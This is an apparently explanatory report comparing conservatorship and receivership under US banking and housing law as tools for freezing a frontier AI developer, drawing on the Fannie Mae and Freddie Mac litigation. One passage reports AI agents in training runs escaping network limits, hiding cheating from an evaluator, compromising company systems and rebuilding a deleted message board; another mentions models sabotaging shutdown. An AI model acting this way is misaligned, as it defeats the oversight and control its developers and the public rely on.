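# Conservator or receiver: which legal mandate could freeze frontier AI work?

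## What are conservators and receivers, and why consider one for an AI developer?

Conservatorship and receivership are legal procedures that transfer control of a company from its owners and managers to an outside person or agency. US federal law uses them mainly for banks and other financial firms. A conservator keeps the firm running, preserves its assets and tries to make it financially sound again. A receiver, in the federal banking and housing statutes, winds the firm up and turns its assets into money for the people with claims on it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, usually acts as receiver when a US bank fails. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has been conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that back much of the American mortgage market, since September 2008.

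This report calls both conservators and receivers "custodians", meaning people or agencies that control a firm or its assets in place of the owners and managers. A custodian's mandate is the purpose, duties and powers that the law gives it.

Custodians are usually appointed when a firm is insolvent or close to it. A firm is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Its property then cannot cover all its creditors' claims, so each creditor gains by seizing something before the others do. A custodian stops this, and also replaces people who have bad incentives. For example, shareholders with nothing left to lose may favor a desperate gamble, because they would get any winnings while creditors would bear further losses.

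What happens next depends largely on whether the firm is worth more operating than liquidated. A going concern, meaning a business that is operating and likely to continue, is often worth more than its parts. A bank with trained staff, working computers and loyal customers will usually sell for more whole than as a list of loans and a set of buildings. Liquidation ends the firm. The custodian sells or transfers the assets and pays claims in order of priority, with shareholders last. Lawyers generally expect a receiver to end the rights of shareholders and managers, and a conservator to exercise those rights temporarily and then return them.

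### Where the two offices come from

The office of receiver is much older than that of conservator. The English courts of chancery, which offered remedies that common-law courts did not, appointed receivers to protect land while its ownership was in dispute. The receiver collected the rents, protected the property from damage and neglect, and answered to the court. American judges inherited the power and still use it, sometimes in cases that don't involve debt. In 1995 a court put the medical service of the District of Columbia's jail under a receiver because the District had repeatedly failed to carry out court orders. That receivership lasted until 2000. In 2005 a federal judge also put health care in California's prisons under a receiver.

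A court-appointed receiver gets its powers from the judge's order, so the job can range from holding a disputed asset until a lawsuit ends to running a prison medical system. For failed banks, Congress set the receiver's job by statute. The National Bank Act of 1864 allowed the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to appoint a receiver to close a failed bank, collect on its loans and pay its creditors.

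The bank conservator dates from the panic of March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. Some of the banks were beyond saving and others were only short of cash, but a receiver would have liquidated either kind. The Bank Conservation Act, part of the emergency legislation Congress passed on March 9, let the Comptroller of the Currency instead appoint a conservator to preserve a national bank's assets for its depositors and other creditors while officials worked out whether it could reopen.

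The word "conservator" is more familiar from state guardianship law. In many states, a judge can appoint a conservator to manage the money or daily care of an adult who cannot manage alone. This kind of conservator protects a person and resembles the corporate kind only in controlling someone else's affairs for a time.

### What a frontier developer owns, and why a government might want it kept

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its central asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Weights are cheap to store but hard to secure, because anyone with access can copy them like any other file and leave the original in place. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that frontier models depreciate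 within months, as soon as newer ones appear.

AI developers often don't own the chips that train and run their models. Developers without enough data centers of their own rent from companies like Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which expected to spend roughly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A custodian who took over such a developer would also take over its leases and the bills due under them.

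An AI developer also holds training data and records of users' conversations, some of them intimate. It runs services on which hospitals, banks and government agencies may depend. The knowledge of its research staff is the hardest thing to hold, because no one can own it and the staff take it with them when they resign.

The reasons for wanting to stop the research are clearest in the events of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. Also in September, a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly reported that between May and July,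 AI agents in OpenAI's training runs and security tests had bypassed network restrictions, tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but they built another within days of the tests restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance of control over more capable systems.

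Rosenbacke and colleagues find that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They propose a supervisor with authority to stop work, to be established in stages that begin with published records and end with a law. The supervisor would not need to take possession of the company. A custodian would be a much more drastic measure, and the case for one depends on what happens to the assets once work stops.

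Destroying an AI developer's models would be irreversible, and the decision to stop its work might turn out to be mistaken or only temporary. It would also erase evidence, since researchers who want to know why a model misbehaved need the model and its logs. A sale might move the work to another laboratory. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the model weights would go to the highest bidder. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for failing banks and AI companies from the policy group New Consensus, rests partly on the fear that this bidder would be a foreign adversary. Running the business as before would let AI research continue, because research is much of a frontier laboratory's business and its models now help to do it. A government with these worries would want a freeze, which would stop the firm from developing more capable AI while keeping its models, hardware, records and know-how intact.

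### The debate over state control

Public argument about the leading AI firms in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about who should own them, rather than conservatorship or receivership. In 2025 the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed a tax that large AI firms would pay in stock, and the federal government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill that would take 50 percent of the equity of the largest AI companies for a public fund under seven commissioners. Avi-Yonah describes the bill in detail in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* President Trump was also considering public stakes, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a 5 percent stake.

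Others want full public ownership. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait for the market to reject OpenAI and Anthropic, then turn their research arms into something like national laboratories and run their computing as a utility. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues against leaving it with its present owners. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, was telling fellow executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize".

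The opponents fall into two camps. Free-market advocates object to state power itself. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), places the proposals in a long line of calls to manage new technologies centrally, and the Cato Institute (2026) sees both the Sanders bill and Trump's interest in equity as means of state control. Critics of the technology industry object to rescuing it. Ramzanali would refuse AI firms a bailout after a crash and build a public cloud from their stranded data centers. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that technology companies are not like banks, and that their collapse would not spread through the financial system in a comparable way. If that is right, the usual justification for seizing a bank does not apply to AI developers, and a law to freeze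 AI research would need its own justification, presumably the danger of the research.

Owning part of an AI company is a poor way to stop its research. Avi-Yonah notes that the Bearer-Friend and Polcz plan carries only limited governance rights, and he would add a "golden share", which gives the state control over certain decisions. Even with control rights, a treasury that owns half of an AI company gains when the company grows. Bearer-Friend and Polcz count that shared interest in the share price as an advantage, but it would be a conflict of interest for a government that wanted the research to stop. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, accordingly asks separately which ownership mechanisms share out AI's gains and which ones strengthen public oversight.

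A smaller part of the debate concerns government authority without ownership, which comes closer to a freeze. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an overview from mid-2026, argues that the real issues are who has custody of the models and who decides on their release. It expects the government to move in stages, from reporting rules to conditions on training and release and then to close integration with defense work, with outright seizure as a last resort after a crisis. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. The government had already directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the episode showed that there was no settled way to resolve such a dispute. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic institutions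 should determine the pace of AI development, but it would limit the federal evaluator to testing models and recommending precautions, with no power to block a release.

### Proposals for a stop order and for a custodian

A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would let the government stop a model without appointing a custodian. According to Tom's Hardware, the Secretary of Homeland Security could respond to a grave incident by ordering a developer to throttle a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. Qualifying incidents would include ten or more deaths, $100 million in economic damage, and a model's sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records. The bill covers much of what a freeze needs and would cost far less than a takeover. But the existing managers would carry out the order themselves, under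 pressure from investors and rivals, and would remain in charge of everything the order did not mention. A custodian is worth considering if the government does not trust the managers to carry out the order, or if the firm cannot afford to keep its staff and data centers while idle.

New Consensus proposes both receivers and conservators for AI developers. Its plan would create a Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or "FDIC-Tech", as receiver for insolvent technology firms that a new federal council had designated as systemically important. The agency could seize such a firm, remove its management and operate it through a bridge institution, a temporary company that takes over a failed firm's business. A designated firm that was failing or likely to fail would also enter a federal conservatorship, like those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with a mandate to keep services running for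 the public benefit. Most of the staff would stay. A frontier laboratory would then become a public research institute, based on the European physics laboratory CERN, working on safety and open "public option" models.

The preservation provisions are the most useful for a freeze. FDIC-Tech could order a failing company not to delete data or weights, and the order would override any internal "kill switch" and any contract requiring destruction on insolvency. It would also protect models from forced deletion, a penalty the Federal Trade Commission has used in privacy cases against models built on improperly gathered data. To keep the assets out of a bankruptcy auction, the plan would have the President use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to allocate the firm's computing power and intellectual property to the agency.

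Still, the plan is far from a research freeze. It takes effect only when a developer fails financially, so it would not cover one with plenty of cash and a dangerous research program. The conservator's first duty would be to keep services running, and the institute that followed would keep building models. The plan also doesn't clearly distinguish a conservator from a receiver. It cites the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose shares survived the 2008 takeover, but it would wipe out the developer's shareholders, which is closer to what a receiver does.

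New Consensus's plan, like any other of this kind, would need an act of Congress, because existing federal statutes do not cover AI developers. The FDIC's ordinary powers concern insured banks. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 (the Recovery Act), which lets FHFA act as conservator or receiver, covers Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other financial institutions. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extends to certain other financial companies, and the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) describes its purpose as reducing the risks from the failure of systemically important financial institutions. A judge might appoint a receiver over an AI company during a lawsuit, but that would require a plaintiff with a legal claim, and the receivership would last only as long as the court saw a need for it. The drafters of a law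 creating a standing power to take over a frontier developer and halt its research would have to decide which parts of the two older mandates to copy.

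## What does the law tell each of them to do?

Two federal statutes set out the mandates in the most detail. Section 1821 of title 12 of the U.S. Code covers banks and savings institutions with insured deposits. Section 4617 of the same title, *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, is the part of the Recovery Act that governs FHFA takeovers. Before 2008, the law allowed only a conservator for a failing Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and barely described the conservator's powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009), Congress filled this gap by modeling the Recovery Act closely on the bank statute. Many clauses match almost word for word, so the few differences in wording stand out.

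### Powers that both custodians have

A conservator and a receiver start with the same control. On appointment, either one succeeds "by operation of law", without a vote or deed of transfer, to all the rights and powers of the firm and to those that its shareholders, directors and officers had over it. Either may then operate the firm, conduct all its business, collect the money owed to it, and "preserve and conserve" its property. Either may also let officers or directors keep performing chosen functions, which allows a small agency to control a very large company. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac got new chief executives and new boards in 2008, according to FHFA's 2011 rule, *Conservatorship and Receivership*.

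Either custodian may sell. Under the Recovery Act, FHFA can transfer or sell any asset or liability of a firm in default without anyone's approval or consent. The bank statute adds a power to merge the bank with another, but a transfer to another existing bank needs the banking regulator's approval. A custodian of either kind that sells must maximize the net present value of the return, minimize losses, and treat bidders fairly and consistently. This duty does not require a sale. But if Congress copied it into a law on AI developers, a custodian selling a model's weights would have to seek the best price, and the clause has no exception for a dangerous buyer.

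Both custodians also get protection from the firm's creditors and business partners while they assess the firm. A court must pause any lawsuit involving the firm for up to 45 days if a conservator asks, or up to 90 if a receiver asks. Under the Recovery Act, the other party to most contracts cannot cancel or declare a default during the same periods without the custodian's consent. The custodian may also enforce most contracts that would otherwise end because of the firm's insolvency or the custodian's appointment. If an AI developer rents its chips, a clause like this would stop the supplier from switching them off in the first weeks.

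No other agency may direct the FDIC or FHFA as custodian, and no court may "restrain or affect" FHFA's use of its powers except where the statute allows it. The firm has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove FHFA, and the bank statute allows a similar suit after certain appointments. Both laws let the custodian take any authorized action that it considers to be in the best interests of the firm or the custodian's own agency, and the bank statute also lets it act in the best interests of depositors.

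A bank in conservatorship is still an operating bank, so its ordinary regulator continues to supervise it. An AI conservatorship could work the same way, with one agency running the company and another checking what it does with the models.

### Where the instructions differ

The operative verbs in the statutes separate the two roles less clearly than the usual summary does, which is that a conservator restores a firm and a receiver liquidates it. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the offices this way, and FHFA gives them the same two goals.

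| | Bank statute (12 U.S.C. 1821) | Recovery Act (12 U.S.C. 4617) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservator | "may" take action necessary to make the bank sound and solvent, and appropriate to carry on its business and preserve its assets | "may" do the same for the regulated firm |
| Receiver | "may" place the bank in liquidation and realize upon its assets, with regard to local credit conditions | "shall" place the firm in liquidation and realize upon its assets, in the manner FHFA thinks appropriate |
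| Compulsory receivership | None in this section | After 60 days of insolvency or of general failure to pay debts |
| Shareholders in a receivership | Last in the order of payment | Last in the order of payment, with all other rights ended |

Both statutes give a conservator the power to restore an institution's soundness and solvency, but neither orders it to do so. In the first two rows of the table, the only command is to FHFA's receiver. FHFA nevertheless wrote in 2011 of its "statutory mission to restore soundness and solvency", and Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders later fought in court over how much freedom the word "may" gives the conservator.

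The bank receiver's "may" probably leaves less freedom than it seems to. Under the bank statute, the FDIC must accept the job whenever a regulator appoints a receiver for a federally chartered bank "for the purpose of liquidation or winding up". The regulator has then already settled the purpose, and the FDIC chooses only the method and timing. By contrast, the FDIC can turn down a conservatorship.

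The "shall" in the Recovery Act is less strict than it looks. FHFA must liquidate, but it chooses how, and it may not revoke the charter of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. It must transfer the charter to a temporary successor company, a form of bridge institution. The old company is wound up, but much of its business could continue.

FHFA's proposed rule would have let a receiver continue the firm's public mission and support the housing market. The twelve Federal Home Loan Banks objected that these were jobs for a conservator, since a receiver has to liquidate. FHFA largely agreed and changed the text. It added that a receiver may still need to run some operations for a time while it winds up the rest.

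The conservator's clause is the hardest to reconcile with a freeze, because it combines carrying on the business with preserving the assets. The two are compatible at a bank, which soon loses its customers and much of its value if it stops serving them, but they conflict at a frontier laboratory, because freezing research would stop part of the business.

The two laws also differ, less importantly, on old records, which would matter to anyone who wanted to keep evidence of how a model was trained. Six years after its appointment, a bank's receiver may destroy records it considers unnecessary, unless a court, an agency or another law forbids it. Subject to the same exceptions, it may destroy records that were already ten years old when it was appointed much sooner. FHFA must wait until six years after the conservatorship or receivership ends. The bank rule would be a poor template for a law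 on AI developers.

### The grounds for appointment

What has gone wrong at a firm does not determine which kind of custodian it gets. Each statute has a single list of grounds, which applies to conservators and receivers alike. The bank statute has thirteen and the Recovery Act has twelve. In both, a regulator may appoint either custodian if the firm:

- owes more than it owns, or is likely to be unable to pay its debts in the normal course of business;
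- has suffered or will probably suffer losses that use up nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of rebuilding it;
- is undercapitalized and cannot recover, or fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan for doing so;
- is critically undercapitalized;
- has lost substantial assets or earnings through lawbreaking or unsafe practices;
- is breaking the law or acting unsafely in a way likely to cause insolvency or weaken it;
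- is in an unsafe or unsound condition to do business;
- has willfully violated a final cease-and-desist order;
- has hidden its books, records or assets, or refused to let examiners inspect them;
- has been guilty of a money-laundering offense, according to a notice from the Attorney General; or
- consents, through its board, shareholders or members.

The extra ground for banks is the loss of insured status.

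The Congressional Research Service notes that a regulator can act before a firm is insolvent, but none of the listed grounds requires it to act. Several grounds concern conduct, so even a solvent firm can lose control of its affairs for hiding records from examiners or defying a final order. These grounds would be easier to apply to an AI developer than the financial ones, but New Consensus's plan has no equivalent to them.

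Directors have an incentive to use the consent ground, because under both statutes those who agree to the appointment in good faith are not liable for it to shareholders or creditors. A similar clause might appeal to a board that has concluded its research is too dangerous to continue but fears a shareholder lawsuit if it stops.

The regulator can therefore choose almost freely between a conservator and a receiver, usually without notice or a hearing. FHFA's director makes that choice for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Comptroller of the Currency makes it for national banks. Bank regulators have mostly chosen receivers. In an archived handbook on failed banks, the FDIC reported that neither the Comptroller nor any state authority had ever appointed it conservator, and that the regulator of savings institutions had done so once. Most of the experience with conservatorship at that time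 came from the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), which handled failed savings institutions from 1989 to 1995.

### When a conservatorship has to end

FHFA can no longer choose between conservatorship and receivership if the firm stays insolvent. Under the Recovery Act, the director must appoint FHFA as receiver after finding in writing that, for the past 60 calendar days, either the firm's obligations have exceeded its assets or the firm has not generally been paying its debts as they fall due, excluding debts in genuine dispute. Once a firm becomes critically undercapitalized, the director must check both conditions within 30 days and at least once every 30 days after that. Appointing a receiver immediately ends any conservatorship.

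This gives a conservator about two months to find capital for an insolvent firm. The conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lasted because the Treasury kept supplying capital. It at first agreed to buy up to $100 billion of senior preferred stock in each company. FHFA wrote in 2011 that it had already drawn on this support several times to prevent the negative net worth that would have triggered compulsory receivership.

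A frozen AI developer might need similar help, because stopping its research and shutting down its services would remove most of its income while it still had to pay for computing and salaries. Under the 60-day rule, a conservator without outside money would soon have to give way to a receiver, whose job is to liquidate. A law that copied the rule without providing funds could therefore lead to the developer being sold off instead of kept frozen.

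### What shareholders and creditors keep

A conservator exercises the shareholders' powers, but the shares continue to exist. A receivership under the Recovery Act ends all the rights and claims that shareholders and creditors have against the firm's assets or charter, except the right to payment. Payment follows a fixed order: the receiver's expenses, general creditors, subordinated creditors and finally shareholders. In a bank receivership, depositors come immediately after the receiver's expenses. The FDIC observes that ordinary unsecured creditors recover nothing in most cases, because deposits make up most of a failed bank's debts.

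A receiver needs to know who has a claim on the money, so both statutes set a timetable:

1. The receiver promptly publishes a notice telling creditors to submit their claims by a certain date, at least 90 days away. It repeats the notice about one month and two months later, and mails a copy to every creditor in the firm's books.
2. It has 180 days from the filing of each claim to allow or reject it, unless the creditor agrees in writing to an extension. A rejection must include reasons.
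3. A creditor whose claim it rejects, or does not decide in time, has 60 days to go to court. After that the rejection is final.

A creditor who files on the last day of the shortest permitted notice period and hears nothing would wait about nine months from the first notice before suing. Creditors with collateral can ask for a decision within 90 days if they say the normal procedure would cause them irreparable injury.

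A conservator has no such procedure, because in principle the firm keeps paying its bills. Old claims therefore stay unresolved, and the assets may be more exposed to creditors. The Recovery Act forbids courts to let creditors seize assets in a receiver's possession, but that clause does not mention conservators. Lawyers for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders argued in comments on the 2011 rule that a creditor with a court judgment could therefore seize the companies' property during the conservatorship. FHFA answered that a money judgment establishes what a firm owes without ordering it to pay, and that courts are reluctant to make a conservator spend money it is supposed to preserve. A separate clause protects "property of the Agency" from seizure when FHFA acts in either role, which would answer the objection if it covers everything the conservator has taken over. A law meant to keep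 model weights and chips in one place would do better to state expressly whether creditors can seize assets under conservatorship.

### Repudiation, and the branch offices in Minnesota

Under either statute, a conservator or receiver may also repudiate any contract or lease that the firm made before the appointment, if it considers the agreement burdensome and decides that repudiating it will help the orderly administration of the firm's affairs. The other party can claim its direct losses, but not lost profits or punitive damages. A landlord can claim only overdue rent and the rent up to the date of the repudiation notice or the date it takes effect, whichever is later. The FDIC notes that this power is broader than that of a bankruptcy trustee, who can reject only contracts that both sides still have to perform.

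The decision must come within a "reasonable period" after appointment, a term neither statute defines. Early versions of the 1989 law that created the bank provision allowed 90 days, but Congress removed that limit. FHFA later set the period at 18 months for its own cases. The Federal Home Loan Banks had asked for six months, but FHFA said its experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed how long it could take to understand a complicated firm's contracts.

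The best-known case on repudiation, the Eighth Circuit's *Resolution Trust Corporation v. Cedarminn Building Limited Partnership* (1992), is also the fullest judicial account of the difference between a conservator and a receiver. It concerned a Minneapolis savings institution called Midwest Federal. In 1985 and 1986, Midwest Federal sold nineteen branch offices at inflated prices to look healthier than it was. The buyers were a group of investment partnerships known together as CedarMinn. Midwest Federal lent them the full purchase price and then rented the branches back. The trial court found that the rents were more than five times the market rate.

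Regulators declared Midwest Federal insolvent in February 1989, and its business passed to a new institution under a conservator. The RTC took over as conservator that August. It kept the branches open, paid the rent, tried to negotiate better terms and looked for a buyer for the whole business. No buyer appeared, partly because nobody wanted the leases. In October 1990 the RTC sold the deposits to other institutions and became receiver. It repudiated the leases 24 days later.

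CedarMinn argued that this was too late because the RTC had only one period in which to decide, and it had begun fourteen months earlier, when the RTC could first have made the decision. The trial court agreed. The Eighth Circuit reversed, holding that the conservator and the receiver each have their own right to repudiate and their own reasonable period in which to use it.

Part of the argument was about grammar. The two short subsections on repudiation refer to a "conservator or receiver" seven times, and courts normally read words joined by "or" as having separate meanings. The judges also noted which of the statute's clauses apply to both offices and which to only one, and concluded that Congress had chosen its words carefully.

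The court's practical argument is more useful here. "A conservator needs an open door; a receiver does not," it wrote, because a conservator needs offices to serve customers, while a receiver is closing the business. If the RTC had been forced to make a final decision on each lease at the start, it would have had to judge the leases as though it were closing the business while still running it. In another example the court gave, from Massachusetts, the RTC as conservator repudiated a lease on empty premises within a month but kept the lease on premises it was using, which it gave up only after becoming receiver.

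The Minnesota leases were a bad deal no matter who ran the institution. By May 1989, managers had concluded that the leases were seriously hurting its finances. The conservator kept them because the branches had to stay open while there was still some hope of selling the business whole.

The court found support in the Conference Report on the 1989 law, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the final text. They wrote that a conservator "operates or disposes of an institution as a going concern". A receiver can close the institution and sell its assets. According to this account, a conservator can also dispose of the firm, provided the business stays intact.

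CedarMinn replied that the distinction was mostly paperwork. It relied on a Florida trial court's observation that the RTC often moved an institution back and forth between conservators and receivers, and that the change frequently amounted to a "blanket signing of papers". Other cases make this plausible. In March 1990 the RTC became receiver of a Florida savings bank, Pioneer Federal, and on the same day became conservator of a new bank with the same name and nearly all the same assets. The Eighth Circuit admitted that the RTC might use a change of title to put off decisions indefinitely, but declined to treat the two roles as interchangeable.

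Other appeals courts sided with the Eighth Circuit. In *Resolution Trust Corporation v. United Trust Fund, Inc* (1995), the Eleventh Circuit adopted its reasoning and rejected the Florida ruling on which CedarMinn had relied. The Second Circuit's *1185 Ave. of Americas Associates v. Resolution Trust Corp* (1994) concerned a floor of a Manhattan office building that a savings bank used as its headquarters. The RTC kept the lease for almost a year as conservator, then repudiated it 90 days after becoming receiver, which relieved the agency of about $7 million in future rent. The landlord warned that the RTC would change its title whenever it wanted another chance to cancel a contract, but the judges saw no evidence of this. They compared a conservator to the trustee in a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which is usually a reorganization, and a receiver to the trustee in a Chapter 7 liquidation, who also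 gets a new period to decide whether to keep a contract.

The Manhattan decision is now the safer authority on timing. The Eighth Circuit partly deferred to the RTC's reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. In the Manhattan case, the Second Circuit gave the RTC less deference because several agencies administered the law, and it reached the same result through its own reading of the statute.

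The paperwork objection is partly right about how quickly the RTC could switch from conservator to receiver. But in all three appeals, the agency became receiver when it had sold the operating business or was about to, and the value of the leases changed with that shift. An AI developer's data centers would raise the same question of whether the leases were worth keeping. A conservator running the company's services would need the chips, while a receiver that had sold the business would want to stop paying for them. A custodian ordered to keep the laboratory intact but idle would have no present use for most of the chips, yet if it repudiated the leases, it would lose hardware the laboratory would need to restart.

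## Must a conservator restore the firm?

Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have spent more than a decade in court over whether a conservator must try to restore a firm or is merely allowed to. In 2012 FHFA, as conservator, agreed that the two companies would pay nearly all their net worth to the Treasury every quarter. The shareholders argued that no conservator could agree to this, because the companies could not recover without keeping their earnings. Their lawsuits are the main test of how far a conservator may depart from rehabilitation.

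### The Treasury agreements

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, pool them, and sell investors securities backed by the pools. By 2007 their portfolios were worth about $5 trillion, almost half of the American mortgage market. In 2008 they lost more than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined, according to the Supreme Court in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). On September 7, 2008, the day after FHFA became their conservator, the Treasury signed agreements that let each company draw money in any quarter when it owed more than it owned, up to $100 billion in total.

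In return the Treasury received a million senior preferred shares in each company. These shares gave it:

- a liquidation preference, meaning an amount it would collect ahead of all other shareholders if the company were liquidated, which started at $1 billion and rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew;
- options to buy up to 79.9 percent of the company's common stock at a nominal price;
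- a right to a regular commitment fee, which it always waived; and
- a cash dividend of 10 percent a year on the liquidation preference.

The companies also promised not to pay anyone else dividends without the Treasury's consent, a term that later mattered in *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (D.C. Cir. 2017).

The first $200 billion soon looked too small, so the Treasury doubled its commitment in May 2009. That December it agreed to cover whatever the companies needed through 2012. By the middle of 2012 they had drawn a little over $187 billion. A 10 percent dividend on that sum came to about $19 billion a year, and the companies repeatedly earned less than they owed. They drew more from the Treasury to make up the difference, and $26 billion of the $187 billion went back to it as dividends. Each of these draws raised the liquidation preference, the amount on which they owed 10 percent, and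 so raised the next dividend. If they had paid every dividend entirely from new draws, the preference would have doubled in about seven years.

The cap on the Treasury's commitment was due to return at the end of 2012, and the Treasury's authority to buy more stock had already expired. After 2012, any dividend the companies paid with borrowed money would reduce the fixed sum meant to cover their losses.

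### The 2012 amendment

On August 17, 2012, FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10 percent dividend with what became known as the "net worth sweep". Each quarter, each company would pay the Treasury all its net worth above a reserve, which began at $3 billion and was to shrink to zero by 2018. A company with nothing above the reserve would pay nothing, so the companies would never again have to borrow to pay a dividend, but they could no longer build up capital in good quarters.

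The companies' finances then improved sharply, and nearly all the gain went to the Treasury.

| Year | Paid to the Treasury | Approximate dividend at the old 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $130 billion | $19 billion |
| 2014 | Over $40 billion | $19 billion |
| 2015 | Almost $16 billion | $19 billion |
| 2016 | Almost $15 billion | $19 billion |
| Total | About $200 billion | About $76 billion |

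The Supreme Court put the difference over the four years at $124 billion or more. All of it came from 2013 and 2014. In the next two years the companies paid less than the old formula would have required, and in the first quarter of 2016 Freddie Mac lost money and paid nothing. But by the end of 2022 the companies had paid the Treasury $151.2 billion more than the fixed dividend would have required, according to Judge Ginsburg (2026) in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*.

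None of these payments reduced the liquidation preference, which is the Treasury's claim on the companies' assets, even though by the end of 2015 the companies had paid the Treasury $241.2 billion, more than they had drawn. Dividends under the original agreements had not reduced the preference either, but after the 2012 change the companies could no longer save up the money to buy their way out of the agreements.

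FHFA and the Treasury later relaxed the terms. They raised the reserve in 2017 and 2019, and in January 2021 suspended cash dividends so that the companies could build capital. But now each dollar of net worth a company gains also adds a dollar to the Treasury's liquidation preference.

### A liquidation in disguise?

The Recovery Act bars courts from restraining FHFA while it acts within its powers as conservator, so shareholders who wanted to undo the amendment had to show that it exceeded those powers. A group of hedge funds, mutual funds and insurance companies tried to do so in a Washington court in 2013. They argued that a conservator must preserve a company's assets, make it solvent and rehabilitate it. They said FHFA was in effect liquidating the companies by signing away their net worth, while still calling itself a conservator. It had also skipped a receiver's notice and claims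 procedure.

The shareholders' best evidence concerned timing. In July and August 2012, Fannie Mae gave FHFA and the Treasury projections in which the two companies would need less than $9 billion in further draws to pay their dividends through 2022. Officials also knew that both companies might soon record a large one-time gain from tax assets. The shareholders argued that the government saw profits coming and changed the dividend formula to capture them. They added that the companies could have taken the less drastic option of letting the liquidation preference grow at 12 percent a year instead of paying 10 percent in cash.

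The Treasury replied that it had taken a longer view. In almost every quarter before the amendment, the companies had needed to borrow more to pay the dividend. Both had told investors in official filings that they did not expect to earn enough to cover it over the long term.

The dispute about timing mattered less than it seemed. When the D.C. Circuit asked whether the argument depended on the companies being profitable, the shareholders' lawyer said it did not. On their theory, a conservator had no power to make such a deal, so the amendment would have been just as unlawful if the companies had been losing large sums. That left the judges to consider what a conservator has the power to do.

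### "May means may"

The D.C. Circuit rejected the shareholders' theory two to one. Judges Millett and Ginsburg relied on the contrast between the conservator's "may" and the receiver's "shall", and saw no reason to think Congress had confused the two words. They read the Act as allowing FHFA to preserve the companies' assets and return them to private operation, but not compelling it to do so "in any judicially enforceable sense".

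The majority also reasoned that even if a conservator had a duty to preserve assets, it would not have to restore the companies to their old condition, in which they built up capital and paid dividends to all their shareholders. The Act names reorganizing a company as one of the purposes of a takeover, and renegotiating a dividend is an ordinary way to reorganize a company's finances. The 2008 agreements had already let the Treasury block every other shareholder's dividends, and the shareholders accepted that those agreements were lawful. In the majority's view, the 2012 amendment only made permanent what was already happening. This somewhat understates the change, because the old formula would have let the companies keep any profit above the 10 percent dividend.

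The majority also refused to look into FHFA's motives. A conservator that takes a permitted step while expecting an eventual receivership is still acting as a conservator, because under the Act, one may lead to the other. FHFA also did not have to rush the companies back to their old business model at the first sign of better results. It could keep them afloat and watch how they performed as markets changed. The judges came close here to describing a conservator that holds a firm and waits, although these firms were doing business the whole time.

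Finally, the shareholders cited the traditional law of conservatorship, under which a conservator acts only for the ward. The majority thought this was irrelevant because Congress had let FHFA act in its own interests as well as the companies', and had given it access to public money on a scale no private conservator could match.

### Judge Brown's dissent

Judge Brown agreed that motives were irrelevant and that courts should leave a conservator alone while it acts as one. But she thought FHFA had stopped acting as one in August 2012. She read the clause about soundness and preservation as setting the limits of a conservator's job, and the clause about liquidation as setting the limits of a receiver's. FHFA could choose either job, but then had to stay within it. She wrote that there is "no such thing as a hybrid conservator-receiver" that can govern a company however it likes until the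 moment of liquidation.

Brown explained the word "may" differently. She argued that Congress used permissive language because a conservator cannot always save a company, and Congress did not want to make failure illegal. In her view, this excuses a conservator who tries to restore a company and fails, but not one who takes the company's money every quarter and so ensures that it cannot pay off its debts.

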